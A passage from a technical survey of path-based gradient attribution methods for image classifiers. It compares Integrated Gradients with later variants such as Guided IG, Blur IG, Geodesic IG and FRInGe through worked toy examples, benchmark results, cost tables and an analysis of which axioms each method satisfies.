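However, the scores add up to 8, while the output rose by only 2. The paper claims completeness for outputs that never fall along the path, but the formula contradicts this. Multiplying each feature's derivative by its change and adding the products gives dF/dα, so the attributions sum to the integral of (dF/dα)², which generally differs from the change in output. Users can correct the total without changing the ranking by multiplying every score by the same number, here ¼. A more serious problem occurs where the output falls, because dF/dα is negative there and reverses every sign, so a pixel that helps lower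 the output gets a positive score.

Most of the weight falls on a short part of the path, which equal steps sample poorly. The method first evaluates the network at 50 evenly spaced points to find where the output rises, then computes 50 gradients, mostly in that region. In one example, 31 of the 50 gradients are in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rises from 0 to 7.2. The map looks as good as one made with 600 equal steps.

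On 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks, Integrated Decision Gradients beat IG, the truncated version, Guided IG and one other path method in all twelve comparisons. In a separate test on ResNet-101, IG's deletion score improved from 0.167 to 0.146 with only the new sampling, to 0.135 with only the new weights, and to 0.110 with both. According to the paper, the weights solve saturation, but the sampling also contributed a good part of the gain.

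### Sharing out each step's output change

Important Direction Gradient Integration (*IDGI*; Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) splits each small step of the path into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. To a first approximation, the change in output during the step, δF, comes entirely from the part along the gradient. The perpendicular part is the source of IG's cancelling background scores.

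The new method replaces the step with a move straight along the gradient g, just long enough to change the output by δF. Multiplying this move by the gradient, feature by feature, gives feature i the amount

(gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²) × δF

so each feature's share of the output change is proportional to its squared gradient. On the first half of the path in the four-feature example, the squares are 4, 1, 1 and 0, and the output rises by 2. The scores are therefore (1.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0). The second half adds nothing because δF is 0.

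However, the scores don't reliably show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. The third feature lowers the output by 4, yet it receives the same positive score as the second, which raises it by 4. A feature can get a negative score only from steps where the output as a whole falls, and in those steps no feature gets a positive score.

The method satisfies completeness exactly, even with a single step, but does not satisfy linearity. The attributions always sum to the change in output, however poorly the gradients represent the path, so checking that sum, the usual test for too few steps, doesn't work. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024), a follow-up study, treats the number of steps as an important parameter of these methods.

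Yang, Wang and Bilgic applied the rule to three kinds of path: IG's straight line, Guided IG's path, and one made of progressively blurred images. They tested eleven networks on 33,000 to 39,000 ImageNet images each, and the insertion score rose in every case. For IG on DenseNet-121, for example, it rose from 0.293 to 0.441.

### A common framework

Myana and colleagues treat such methods as different answers to one question: how should a step's output change be divided among the features? Their general formula adds up the shares over all K steps:

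φᵢ = Σₖ₌₁ᴷ wᵢ(gₖ) × δFₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient at step k, and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. The squared-gradient rule is the case wᵢ = gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ².

IG can also be written approximately in this form. In each step, it attributes gᵢΔxᵢ to feature i, where Δxᵢ is the feature's change during the step. The output change is approximately the sum of these attributions, so IG's weight is gᵢΔxᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼΔxⱼ. If all features change equally, this simplifies to gᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼ.

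The fit is only approximate because IG's weights can be negative or greater than 1. On the first half of the four-feature path, they are 1, ½, −½ and 0. On the second half, the gradients sum to zero, so the weights are undefined, but IG still adds 3 to x₂ and −3 to x₃. IG therefore behaves as if it divides up the output change only where the output is changing.

### Entropy-Regularized IG

The rule that Myana and colleagues propose makes the weights as even as possible, as measured by their entropy, while requiring the weighted average of the squared gradients to reach a minimum. The solution is a softmax of the squared gradients:

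wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how even the shares are. A very high temperature gives every feature the same share, and a very low one gives everything to the feature with the steepest gradient. Myana and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and settled on 3. They also prove a bound on how far a small change to the image can shift the weights, and this bound shrinks as τ grows.

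With τ = 3, the four-feature example gives scores of (1.00, 0.37, 0.37, 0.26). F does not depend on x₄, but x₄ still receives 0.26. Because exp(0) is 1, a feature with zero gradient gets a share, which violates the axiom that an ignored feature must receive 0. The shares also depend on the scale of the output. If F were ten times as large, the squared gradients would be a hundred times as large and x₁ would get nearly all of the output change, whereas the squared-gradient rule would still divide it in the same proportions.

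The main experiments used six ImageNet networks, some convolutional and some transformers, with 200 steps and a black baseline for the path methods. Myana and colleagues also tested five other networks that classified cat and dog breeds. They measured whether pixel rankings matched the network's behaviour, whether the attribution maps overlapped the objects, and how stable and noisy the maps were.

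Entropy-Regularized IG performs about as well as the squared-gradient rule on ranking. Across three tests on six ImageNet networks, it came first in nine of the eighteen comparisons and led the best competitor by 0.44% on average. That lead depends on one result, an insertion score of 0.412 on MobileNetV4 against 0.356 for the runner-up. Without that result, it trails by about 0.4% on average. It also trailed by 0.40% on the pet images.

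Its advantage in locating objects looks much larger, about 28% over the next-best method on ImageNet. On ResNet-101, the overlap between map and object, as a fraction of the total area they cover, averaged 0.162, compared with 0.078 for IG and 0.021 for the squared-gradient rule. But the scoring favours maps with evenly spread values. It rescales each map to between 0 and 1, applies fixed cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95, and averages the results. If a map has a few enormous values, almost every other pixel falls below the lowest cut-off. Yang, Wang and Bilgic instead chose the best cut-off for each image, and found that squared gradients improved localisation on all eleven networks.

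The stability figures need similar care. Myana and colleagues report that small changes to the image disturb their maps about 47 times less than those of the next-best method, averaged over all eleven networks. Two of the three measures used record the absolute change in the map, which is automatically small when the map's values are small. A total attribution of 1 spread evenly over 150,000 values gives a map of length 0.0026, while the same total on one value gives a length of 1. The third measure divides the change by the length of the map. Entropy-Regularized IG still did best on this measure on all six ImageNet networks, but by a factor of 12 on ResNet-101 and only 1.4 on ViT-Base. Its noise scores are also the best on every network, but they depend on scale in the same way as the first two measures.

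Squaring the gradients removes their signs, and one variant restores them. This increased the map's overlap with the object on all six ImageNet networks, reaching 0.251 on ResNet-101, probably because background gradients change sign along the path and cancel. However, the insertion score on ResNet-101 fell from 0.489 to 0.311. Pixels whose gradients cancel can still affect the output when removed, so a map that overlaps more with the object can be a worse guide to what the network uses.

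### The rules side by side

The table shows each rule applied to the four-feature function. SmoothGrad uses 10% noise, Entropy-Regularized IG uses τ = 3, and Local Path Integration uses the single reference (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5).

| Method | How it combines gradients | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Keeps the one at the input | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Mean over noisy copies | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
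| Local Path Integration | Mean along a short line, times the feature's change | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| IG | Mean along the full line, times the feature's change | 2 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| GGIG | Largest value for each feature | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | As IG, with more weight where the output changes fast | 8 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| Important Direction Gradient Integration | Divides output change by squared gradients | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 2 |
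| Entropy-Regularized IG | Divides output change by a softmax of squared gradients | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 2 |

GGIG does not fit the framework of Myana and colleagues, because it never multiplies a gradient by a change in output. Its score of 3 for x₂ comes from the second half of the line, where the output is constant, so the framework would give x₂ a score of zero there whatever the weights. GGIG also collects gradients during ascents that leave the line, and output changes there are not part of the difference in output between the baseline and the input.

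This makes GGIG vulnerable to steep gradients in saturated regions, which the output-weighted methods suppress. But suppressing them is not always right. Setting x₂ to zero would lower the output by 4, while setting x₁ to zero would lower it by only 2. GGIG and IG match this test by ranking x₂ above x₁, but all three output-weighted methods rank x₁ first.

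## Methods that bend the path

Several later methods replace IG's straight line from a baseline to an input with a different path, but keep the rest of its calculation. They usually choose the path to avoid regions where gradients are steep for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

### Attribution along any path

A path is a continuous sequence of images γ(α), with the baseline at γ(0) and the input at γ(1). Along any such path, the attribution of feature i is

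Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which the feature changes. On the straight line this rate is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the formula becomes IG. Every path satisfies completeness, so that property gives no reason to prefer one path over another.

The choice of path can greatly change the attributions, as with the function x₁x₂. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives attributions of (½, ½). A path that first raises x₁ to 1 and then raises x₂ gives (0, 1), because the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is still 0 while x₁ rises. The opposite order gives (1, 0).

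The path makes no difference if the features do not interact. In the earlier four-feature example, each derivative depends only on its own feature, so every path between the same endpoints gives IG's scores of 2, 4, −4 and 0. Bending the path can therefore remove only the noise that comes from interactions. Pixels interact a great deal in a deep network, so a better path could improve the scores considerably, but no path between fixed endpoints can remove a cancellation like that of the 4 and the −4.

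A bent path can also give credit to a pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline, which IG never does. For x₁x₂ with the input (1, 0), IG gives (0, 0), but a path that raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, and finally lowers x₂ back to 0 gives (1, −1). This could help with black objects on a black baseline. However, a longer detour that raises x₂ to 5 gives (5, −5), so a method needs a rule for which detours are reasonable.

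### Metrics and geodesics

Several methods base that rule on a metric, which specifies the length of a small step. The length can depend on where the step starts and which way it goes. Mathematically, a metric assigns a matrix G(x) to each point, and a small step δ from x has the squared length δᵀG(x)δ. If G is the identity matrix everywhere, this is ordinary distance. The length of a whole path is the sum of its small steps:

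L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √(γ′(α)ᵀ G(γ(α)) γ′(α)) dα

A geodesic is the path with the smallest length between two points.

A walker wants to cross a field from the south-west corner, at (0, 0), to the north-east corner, at (3, 3), with distances in kilometres. A strip of mud one kilometre wide runs from north to south through the middle, and every kilometre in the mud counts as five. The straight line crosses the mud diagonally and has a length of 9.9 under this metric. The geodesic heads further north on the firm ground and crosses the mud almost due east. Its length is 8.5, although the walker travels slightly farther, 4.5 kilometres instead of 4.2.

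For attribution, the metric could make distances longer where the network's gradients are steep, or where images look nothing like real photographs. This choice determines which inputs the path avoids.

### Guided IG

Guided IG does not use a metric. Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for a path on which the individual contributions, ∂F/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′, have a small total absolute size. Finding the best such path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided IG makes the cheapest move at each step:

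1. Start from the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the input, select the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels towards their input values, and add each one's derivative times its change to its attribution.
4. Compute the gradient at the new image and repeat until every pixel matches the input.

The pixels with the steepest gradients therefore change last. Halfway along a Guided IG path, the input has some pixels at their final values and others still black, whereas the midpoint of IG's straight line is the whole photograph at half brightness.

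Guided IG moves the features with the smallest gradients first, which can give too little credit to a feature that matters only in combination with others. For F = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 2 + x₂ and x₁. These equal 2 and 0 at the baseline, so x₂ moves first and receives nothing. Then x₁ moves with a derivative of 3 and receives the whole output. Guided IG therefore gives (3, 0), while IG gives (2.5, 0.5). Setting x₂ to zero would lower the output from 3 to 2, so the network uses it. If x₂ were a stray background pixel, a score of 0 might look like successful noise removal, but the rule does not distinguish noise from a feature the network uses.

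Each pixel moves only towards its final value. The total change across all pixels is therefore the same as for IG, and a pixel that equals the baseline still gets an attribution of exactly 0. But the path's Euclidean length can be up to √N times that of the straight line for N features, or about 390 times for a photograph with 150,000 values. It may pass through images that are very unlike the training data.

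To limit this, users can add anchors, which are points on IG's line that the path must pass through. With 20 anchors, Guided IG solves 21 shorter problems in a row. More anchors bring the result closer to IG. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 as a reasonable default. On retina scans, Guided IG without anchors located signs of disease much less accurately than IG, but with 20 anchors it was more accurate than IG.

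Guided IG uses about as many gradients as IG for the same number of steps. But each step depends on the previous gradient, so a processor cannot compute the steps for one image in parallel. It can still process several images at once.

### Blur IG

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replaced the fade from black with a gradual sharpening. Let L(t) be the input after a Gaussian blur of scale t, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Blur IG integrates from a heavily blurred image to the sharp one:

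BlurIGᵢ = ∫ ∂F(L(t))/∂xᵢ × ∂Lᵢ(t)/∂t dt, with t falling from a large value to 0

The user sets a maximum blur and a number of steps. At each step, the method multiplies the gradient at the blurred image by the change in each pixel when the blur decreases slightly.

The argument for this path comes from scale-space theory, which studies images at successive levels of blur. One of its axioms requires that increasing blur never make a local bright spot brighter or a local dark spot darker, so that blurring only removes structure. Among blurs that treat directions and scales evenly, only the Gaussian satisfies this axiom. A straight line from a noise image violates it because the intermediate images contain spots absent from the photograph, and the network may respond to these spots.

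Xu and colleagues tested whether the blurred images are more natural by recording the last wrong class the network predicted before the right one. They then measured the distance between the two classes in WordNet, a tree of related concepts. Over 100 classes with 50 images each, the average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline. The difference is in the expected direction but small.

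Blur IG also shows at what level of detail the network recognises an object. Most of the attribution for a Maltese dog came from the last, finest part of the path, while most of the attribution for a steel arch bridge came earlier, from coarser features. The dogs and bridges fill a similar share of their photographs, so size alone does not explain the difference. Networks probably need fine detail to tell dog breeds apart.

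Blur IG needs no separate baseline image, and Xu and colleagues say it needs no baseline, but the user still has to choose the maximum blur. The blurred photograph keeps the original's overall colours, so the method can't measure how much the network relies on them. It also gives more credit to edges. In the middle of an evenly coloured wall, blurring changes nothing until the blur is wide enough to reach the wall's edge, so those pixels receive almost no credit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards shape. For a baboon, Blur IG emphasised the outline of the head and limbs, while IG with a greyscale version of the photograph as its baseline picked out the pink face. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also found that Blur IG's attributions concentrate along outlines.

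### Manifold IG

Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) assume that photographs lie on or near a curved surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. A straight line between two points on a curved surface leaves it, just as a tunnel between two cities leaves the surface of the Earth. Manifold IG therefore uses a path that stays on the surface.

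To find the surface, the method uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress images and rebuild them. In the experiments, the encoder turned an image of 110,592 numbers into a code of 9,216 numbers, and the decoder g turned such codes back into images. The space of codes is called the latent space. Its metric is

G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z)

where J(z) contains the derivatives of the decoded image with respect to the code z. A small step between codes is therefore as long as the change it causes in the decoded pixels. A geodesic connects two codes with as little total change in the picture as possible.

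To compute the path, the method encodes the baseline and the input and places a series of codes on the straight line between them. It then adjusts the intermediate codes by gradient descent to reduce

½ × Σₖ ‖g(zₖ₊₁) − g(zₖ)‖² / δt

where δt is the spacing of the codes in path time. This pulls each decoded image towards the midpoint of its neighbours, within what the decoder can produce. The adjustment stops after at most 300 rounds. Finally, the method decodes the codes and applies the general path formula to the resulting images.

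In an example with a dog, the area around the nose appears first and the rest of the face later, instead of every pixel brightening at the same rate. The class score also rises more gradually than on IG's straight line and is saturated for much less of the path.

For their experiments, Zaher and colleagues passed whole datasets of pets and flowers through the autoencoder and trained their classifiers on the reconstructions rather than the original photographs, so the images on the path resembled the classifiers' training data. With an ordinary classifier, the path would end at a reconstruction of the photograph rather than the photograph itself, and the attributions would sum to the change in score up to that reconstruction. If the classifier relied on fine texture that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, the map could not show it. Because an all-black baseline is not a natural photograph,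 they also added black images and white images to the autoencoder's training data so that it could reproduce them.

It is also unclear how much the curved path contributes. An earlier method, Enhanced IG, can use the same kind of autoencoder but draws a straight line through the latent space. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets and three networks, using the insertion score minus the deletion score as the measure. The results differed by less than 0.02 in all nine cases. If a straight latent path works about as well, most users can skip the geodesic computation, though they still have to train the autoencoder.

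### Geodesic IG

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, take the metric from the classifier itself, so Geodesic IG needs no model of what images look like. Their metric is

G(x) = ∇F(x)∇F(x)ᵀ

Under this metric, the length of a small step is the absolute change in the output, so the length of a path is the sum of all the output's rises and falls. Salek and Enguehard conclude that geodesics avoid regions with high gradients, and state a theorem connecting geodesics to the absence of cancellation between features.

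The exact metric often does not single out one path. If the output rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, the path has length 1, whatever route it takes and however steep the gradients are. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the straight line and both paths that move one feature at a time are equally short, yet they give attributions of (½, ½), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique in flat regions, but ties are much more common than that. They suggest adding a small multiple of ordinary distance to the metric, which would favour more direct routes among the tied paths. A very large multiple would bring back IG's straight line.

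Their algorithms avoid the problem by using stricter rules. For small problems, the method builds a graph from sampled points, including the baseline and the input. It connects each point to its nearest neighbours and gives each connection a length equal to its ordinary distance times the average size of the gradient along it. A steep region therefore makes every step through it longer, whatever the step's direction. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the shortest chain of connections from the baseline to the input. To attribute the output along this chain, the method should multiply each feature's average gradient on a connection by the feature's change on that connection, but the paper's formula for the graph version uses the feature's total change instead.

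Salek and Enguehard demonstrate this on half-moons, a common test problem with two interlocking crescents of points. Their network's output is almost flat within each crescent and steep in a narrow band between them. IG gives very different scores to points in the same flat region, depending on how far the straight line from the baseline runs inside the steep band. The geodesic takes a short route across the band, which makes the scores more even. With 10,000 sampled points and 15 neighbours for each, the graph was dense enough to connect every point.

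No practical number of samples could cover the space of photographs so densely. For images, Geodesic IG starts from n points on IG's line, γ₁⁰ to γₙ⁰, and moves them to reduce an energy:

E(γ) = Σₖ ( ‖γₖ − γₖ⁰‖ + β‖∇F(γₖ)‖ )

The first term keeps the path close to the straight line, and the second pushes it away from steep gradients. (The published formula has a minus sign before β, which would reward steep gradients, but the text describes a penalty.) The number β sets the balance. If it is too small, the path stays straight, and if it is too large, the path strays far from meaningful images. The method uses stochastic variational inference to learn a normal distribution of deviations for each point, rather than optimising a single path directly. An extra penalty keeps the ends of the path near the baseline and the input.

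Salek and Enguehard say that this energy is a heuristic and does not minimise the path length in their theory. Good results on photographs would therefore support avoiding steep gradients, but not the geodesic metric in particular. The energy also takes a lot of computation, because every adjustment requires differentiating the gradient's size. On one graphics processor, Geodesic IG took about 840 seconds per image, compared with 1 second for IG and 5 for Guided IG. Explaining 100 photographs took 23 hours. Salek and Enguehard did not have the resources to tune β for these experiments, so tuning may improve the results.

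### FRInGe

In FRInGe, Martino and Tschiatschek define the path's endpoints by the network's predictions instead of by images. The path starts at the prediction for the actual input and heads towards the uniform distribution, in which all classes have the same probability. This reference represents complete uncertainty about the image's class, so the user does not have to decide whether black, noise or blur best represents missing information.

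The route between the two distributions is a geodesic under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard way to measure distances between probability distributions. Taking the square root of each probability turns a distribution into a point on a sphere of radius 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. The geodesic is the shortest arc across the sphere. For two distributions p and q at an angle θ, the square roots along the arc are

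s(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ)√p + sin(αθ)√q] / sin θ

and squaring them gives probabilities again. With two classes and a prediction of (0.99, 0.01), the halfway point to (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.82, 0.18). Simple averaging would give (0.745, 0.255). The Fisher–Rao route takes smaller steps in probability when the network is nearly certain.

The harder part is finding images that produce these predictions. For this, FRInGe uses a pullback metric, which measures a change in the image by the change it causes in the prediction:

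G(x) = J(x)ᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J(x)

J(x) contains the derivatives of all the logits with respect to all the pixels, and p is the prediction at x. At each step, the method solves for a change to the image that makes good progress toward the next distribution on the arc without a large jump in the prediction. A numerical solver finds this change in up to 25 rounds, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

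FRInGe limits the size of each step with a fixed maximum, a cap on the estimated change in the prediction, and a cap on the ordinary distance that the image moves. It then assigns each pixel a score equal to the pixel's change multiplied by the average of its derivatives at the two ends of the step. Because the path leads away from the input, the method reverses the signs of the scores at the end.

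With 1,000 classes, the pullback metric gives a non-zero length to at most 999 independent directions, while a typical photograph has about 150,000. The rest have zero length, so the metric alone can't determine the path. FRInGe therefore adds a small penalty on ordinary distance and two smoothness terms, one that discourages speckled changes and another that gradually smooths the image itself.

Much of FRInGe's performance comes from these smoothing terms. In one example without them, the prediction became much less certain while the image barely changed visibly, and the final map was speckled. On ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the version without smoothing scored slightly worse than a simpler one that ignored the pullback metric. The smoothing also makes the result depend on an assumption about images that is unrelated to Fisher–Rao geometry, so anyone applying FRInGe to text or medical records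 would need to replace it.

The table lists the running times on 64 images and the completeness error. This error is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the logit, as a share of that change.

| Network | FRInGe, seconds per image | IG with 300 steps, seconds per image | FRInGe's completeness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55 | 2.9 | 1.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 45 | 9.5 | 41.7% |
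| ResNet-101 | 228 | 11.6 | 18.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 319 | 15.3 | 20.8% |
| VGG-19 | 44 | 2.0 | 1.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 160 | 14.9 | Not reported |

FRInGe is 5 to 22 times slower than IG. It takes 228 seconds on ResNet-101, which is still less than the six and a half minutes estimated for GGIG. It is relatively fast on ResNet-50 because the settings used there allow the prediction to change more at each step. A nearly certain prediction needs at most 42 steps on ResNet-50, compared with about 125 on ResNet-18. The larger steps may also contribute to the 41.7% completeness error on ResNet-50, which is far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues used as a guide for IG.

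The completeness error uses the image that the path reaches, which may not produce the uniform prediction that FRInGe aims for. Even without the cap on image distance, ResNet-50's final predictions were on average as far from uniform as an even spread over only about 88 of the 1,000 classes. For ResNet-18, the figure was about 860. The main experiments use the cap, which reduces the completeness error but leaves the final prediction further from uniform. With the cap, ResNet-18's prediction was at some point almost a third of the maximum possible distance from its target.

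In practice, FRInGe often explains the change from a baseline image for which the network still favors some classes over others. This baseline also varies with the photograph and the network. The solver, the caps and the smoothness terms together produce it, so the user no longer has to choose one.

Martino and Tschiatschek also offer FRInGe-B, a version that needs less computation because it treats the prediction as a choice between the explained class and everything else. The pullback metric then has only one direction with a non-zero length, and a direct formula replaces the repeated solving. FRInGe-B ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. This may not matter when explaining only why the network chose "leopard", but it would matter when explaining why it preferred "leopard" to "jaguar".

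### SIGMA, Spectral IG and Manifold-Aligned Guided IG

SIGMA, the method in *Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, starts from the input and changes it step by step until the network's confidence falls below 1%. At each step, it tries both adding and subtracting a random pattern of positive and negative changes, compares the two confidences, and moves in the direction that lowers the confidence. It scales each step's gradient so that the values sum to that step's drop in confidence, and it averages the totals over seven random paths. The scaling divides by the sum of all the derivatives, so the scores can become very large when positive and negative derivatives nearly cancel.

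SIGMA's main test uncovered 1,000 ImageNet photographs starting with their highest-scoring parts, and measured how quickly the network's confidence recovered. SIGMA scored 0.60 on ResNet-50, against 0.53 for IG and 0.58 for Guided IG. It also scored highest on two other convolutional networks, but on a vision transformer it scored 0.75 against IG's 0.76. In lung scans, SIGMA's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the area marked by radiologists 58% of the time, compared with 94% for IG. The images at the end of its paths look like noisy copies of the original, and people can still recognise the object in them. SIGMA therefore finds changes that fool the network without necessarily removing the information that identifies the object. The random paths are useful because their disagreement shows which parts of a map are unreliable.

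Spectral IG adds an image's strongest patterns first and its weakest last. It treats each colour channel of the difference x − x′ as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to split it into simple components, ordered by strength. The strong components usually hold broad shapes, and the weak ones hold texture and noise. An overlap setting controls how gradually the components appear, and at its maximum of 1 the method becomes IG. Kim and colleagues measured performance as the insertion score minus the deletion score, and Spectral IG did best in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, it scored 0.342, against 0.312 for Blur IG and 0.159 for IG. It took only slightly longer than IG, at 1.21 seconds per image compared with 1.05. However, the order of the components depends on how patterns line up with the pixel grid. A thin horizontal line is a single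 component, while a diagonal one needs about as many components as it has pixels, so tilting a photograph can change the path. In a small test on text, the method came close to IG's results only when the overlap was large.

Manifold-Aligned Guided IG selects features adaptively, as Guided IG does, and keeps the path close to the data manifold, as Manifold IG does. This could address a weakness of Guided IG, which is that the intermediate images on its path may look nothing like photographs. Kim and colleagues describe the method, but neither they nor Martino and Tschiatschek included it in their tests, so their results cannot show whether it outperforms Guided IG or Manifold IG.

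### What each method requires

The times below come from different processors and networks, so each one is meaningful only next to the IG time from the same study.

| Method | What shapes the path | Extra model | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | Size of each pixel's gradient, smallest first | None | About 5 seconds, against 1 for IG |
| Blur IG | Amount of Gaussian blur | None | One gradient and one blurred copy per step |
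| Manifold IG | Geometry of an autoencoder's latent space | Variational autoencoder | Up to 300 rounds of path adjustment, after training the autoencoder |
| Geodesic IG | Size of the classifier's gradient | None | About 840 seconds, against 1 for IG |
| FRInGe | Route from the prediction to the uniform distribution, plus smoothness | None | 44 to 319 seconds, against 2 to 15 for IG |
| SIGMA | Random steps that lower the network's confidence | None | Two predictions and one gradient per step, over seven paths |
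| Spectral IG | Strength of the patterns in the image | None | 1.21 seconds, against 1.05 for IG |
| Manifold-Aligned Guided IG | Gradient size and closeness to the data manifold | Generative model | Not measured in either comparison |

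## What the theory proves and fails to prove

IG owes much of its standing to its axioms, and several later papers claim that their methods keep these axioms or add to them. Rahman and colleagues wanted GGIG to satisfy implementation invariance and sensitivity, but it satisfies only implementation invariance.

### GGIG and the axioms

GGIG keeps implementation invariance because it uses only the function's derivatives. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, so gradient ascent produces the same images and values for both. A feature that the function ignores has a derivative of 0 everywhere, so its score is 0. GGIG also preserves symmetry. If two features are interchangeable and equal in both the baseline and the input, their derivatives match at every starting point and each ascent step moves them by the same amount.

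Rahman and colleagues wrongly write that vanilla gradients violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues state that gradients have this property. They criticized DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that work backwards through the network and replace derivatives with finite differences. The chain rule ensures that derivatives combine to the same result however a network arranges its layers, but it does not guarantee this for finite differences. The mistake matters because GGIG's scores are themselves gradients, so they would depend on a network's architecture if vanilla gradients did.

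GGIG violates sensitivity for features that lower the output. One example is F(x) = −min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a zero baseline. The output falls from 0 to −1 and x is the only feature, so its score should not be 0. The derivative is −1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. Gradient ascent moves the unsaturated points towards smaller values of x, where the derivative is still −1, and leaves the saturated points where they are. The largest derivative is therefore 0, so GGIG gives x a score of 0, while IG gives −1.

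GGIG does better when the output rises. With a black baseline, pixels can only get brighter, so if a single pixel raised the output, its derivative must be positive somewhere on the line. GGIG detects this if one of its points falls there. In a real network few derivatives are exactly 0, so a pixel that lowered the logit is more likely to get a small positive score than a score of 0.

GGIG also lacks completeness, as its score of 10 for min(10x, 1) showed, and it lacks linearity. For x₁x₂ at (1, 0), ten ascent steps of size 0.1 gave scores of (1.12, 1.47). If GGIG were linear, doubling the function would double these scores to (2.24, 2.94). Instead, GGIG returns (6.08, 6.30), because doubling the gradients also lengthens each ascent step. Adding up the GGIG maps of an ensemble's members therefore does not give the map of the ensemble.

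### Why path methods are complete

Over a short step, a path method gives each feature its derivative times its change. These products add up to the change in output during the step, and the steps add up to the change over the whole path:

Σᵢ Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα = ∫₀¹ dF(γ(α))/dα dα = F(x) − F(x′)

The route drops out, so only the endpoints matter.

The 2017 proof of completeness for IG assumed only that F is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. They proved completeness for functions that have derivatives at almost every point of the path and whose output never changes by more than a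 fixed multiple of the distance moved. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the second condition.

That last condition fails for the function max(x₁, x₂) on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where x₁ and x₂ are equal at every point and neither partial derivative exists. A program that breaks ties in favour of x₁ returns the attributions (1, 0), which have the right total but treat two interchangeable features differently. Such ties can also occur in networks with max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, when part of an image is evenly coloured.

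Sundararajan and colleagues derived sensitivity from completeness by arguing that if only one feature changes, it must receive the whole difference in output. This holds for IG because unchanged features get 0, but it can fail if a path moves an unchanged feature away and back. For example, with the function x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 1) and the input (1, 1), only x₁ differs and the output rises from 0 to 1. A path that lowers x₂ to 0, raises x₁ to 1 and then restores x₂ attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because the output changes only in the last stretch. Under Geodesic IG's exact metric, this path is as short as the straight line, since the output never falls along it.

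The table assumes exact integrals and, for SmoothGrad, enough noise samples. It omits implementation invariance, which all these methods have.

| Method | Sensitivity | Zero for unused features | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GGIG | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
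| Integrated Decision Gradients | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Important Direction Gradient Integration, straight line | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entropy-Regularized IG | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guided IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Geodesic IG, exact metric | Not always | Yes | Yes | No | Not always |

Guided IG loses linearity because its path depends on the model. For 2x₁ + x₁x₂ at (1, 1), it gave attributions of (3, 0). Its attributions must be (2, 0) for 2x₁ alone and, by completeness and symmetry, (½, ½) for x₁x₂, so linearity would require the sum, (2.5, 0.5).

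Important Direction Gradient Integration can break sensitivity because unchanged features share the credit. Suppose the output rises by 2 while the changed feature has half of the total squared gradient, then falls by 1 while that feature has all of it. The feature receives 1 and then −1, for a total of 0, even though the output rose by 1 overall. The shares in Entropy-Regularized IG allow similar cancellations.

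Salek and Enguehard argue that Geodesic IG preserves symmetry, but ties between shortest paths undermine the argument. For the function x₁x₂, one of the tied paths gives attributions of (0, 1), even though the function is symmetric in its two inputs.

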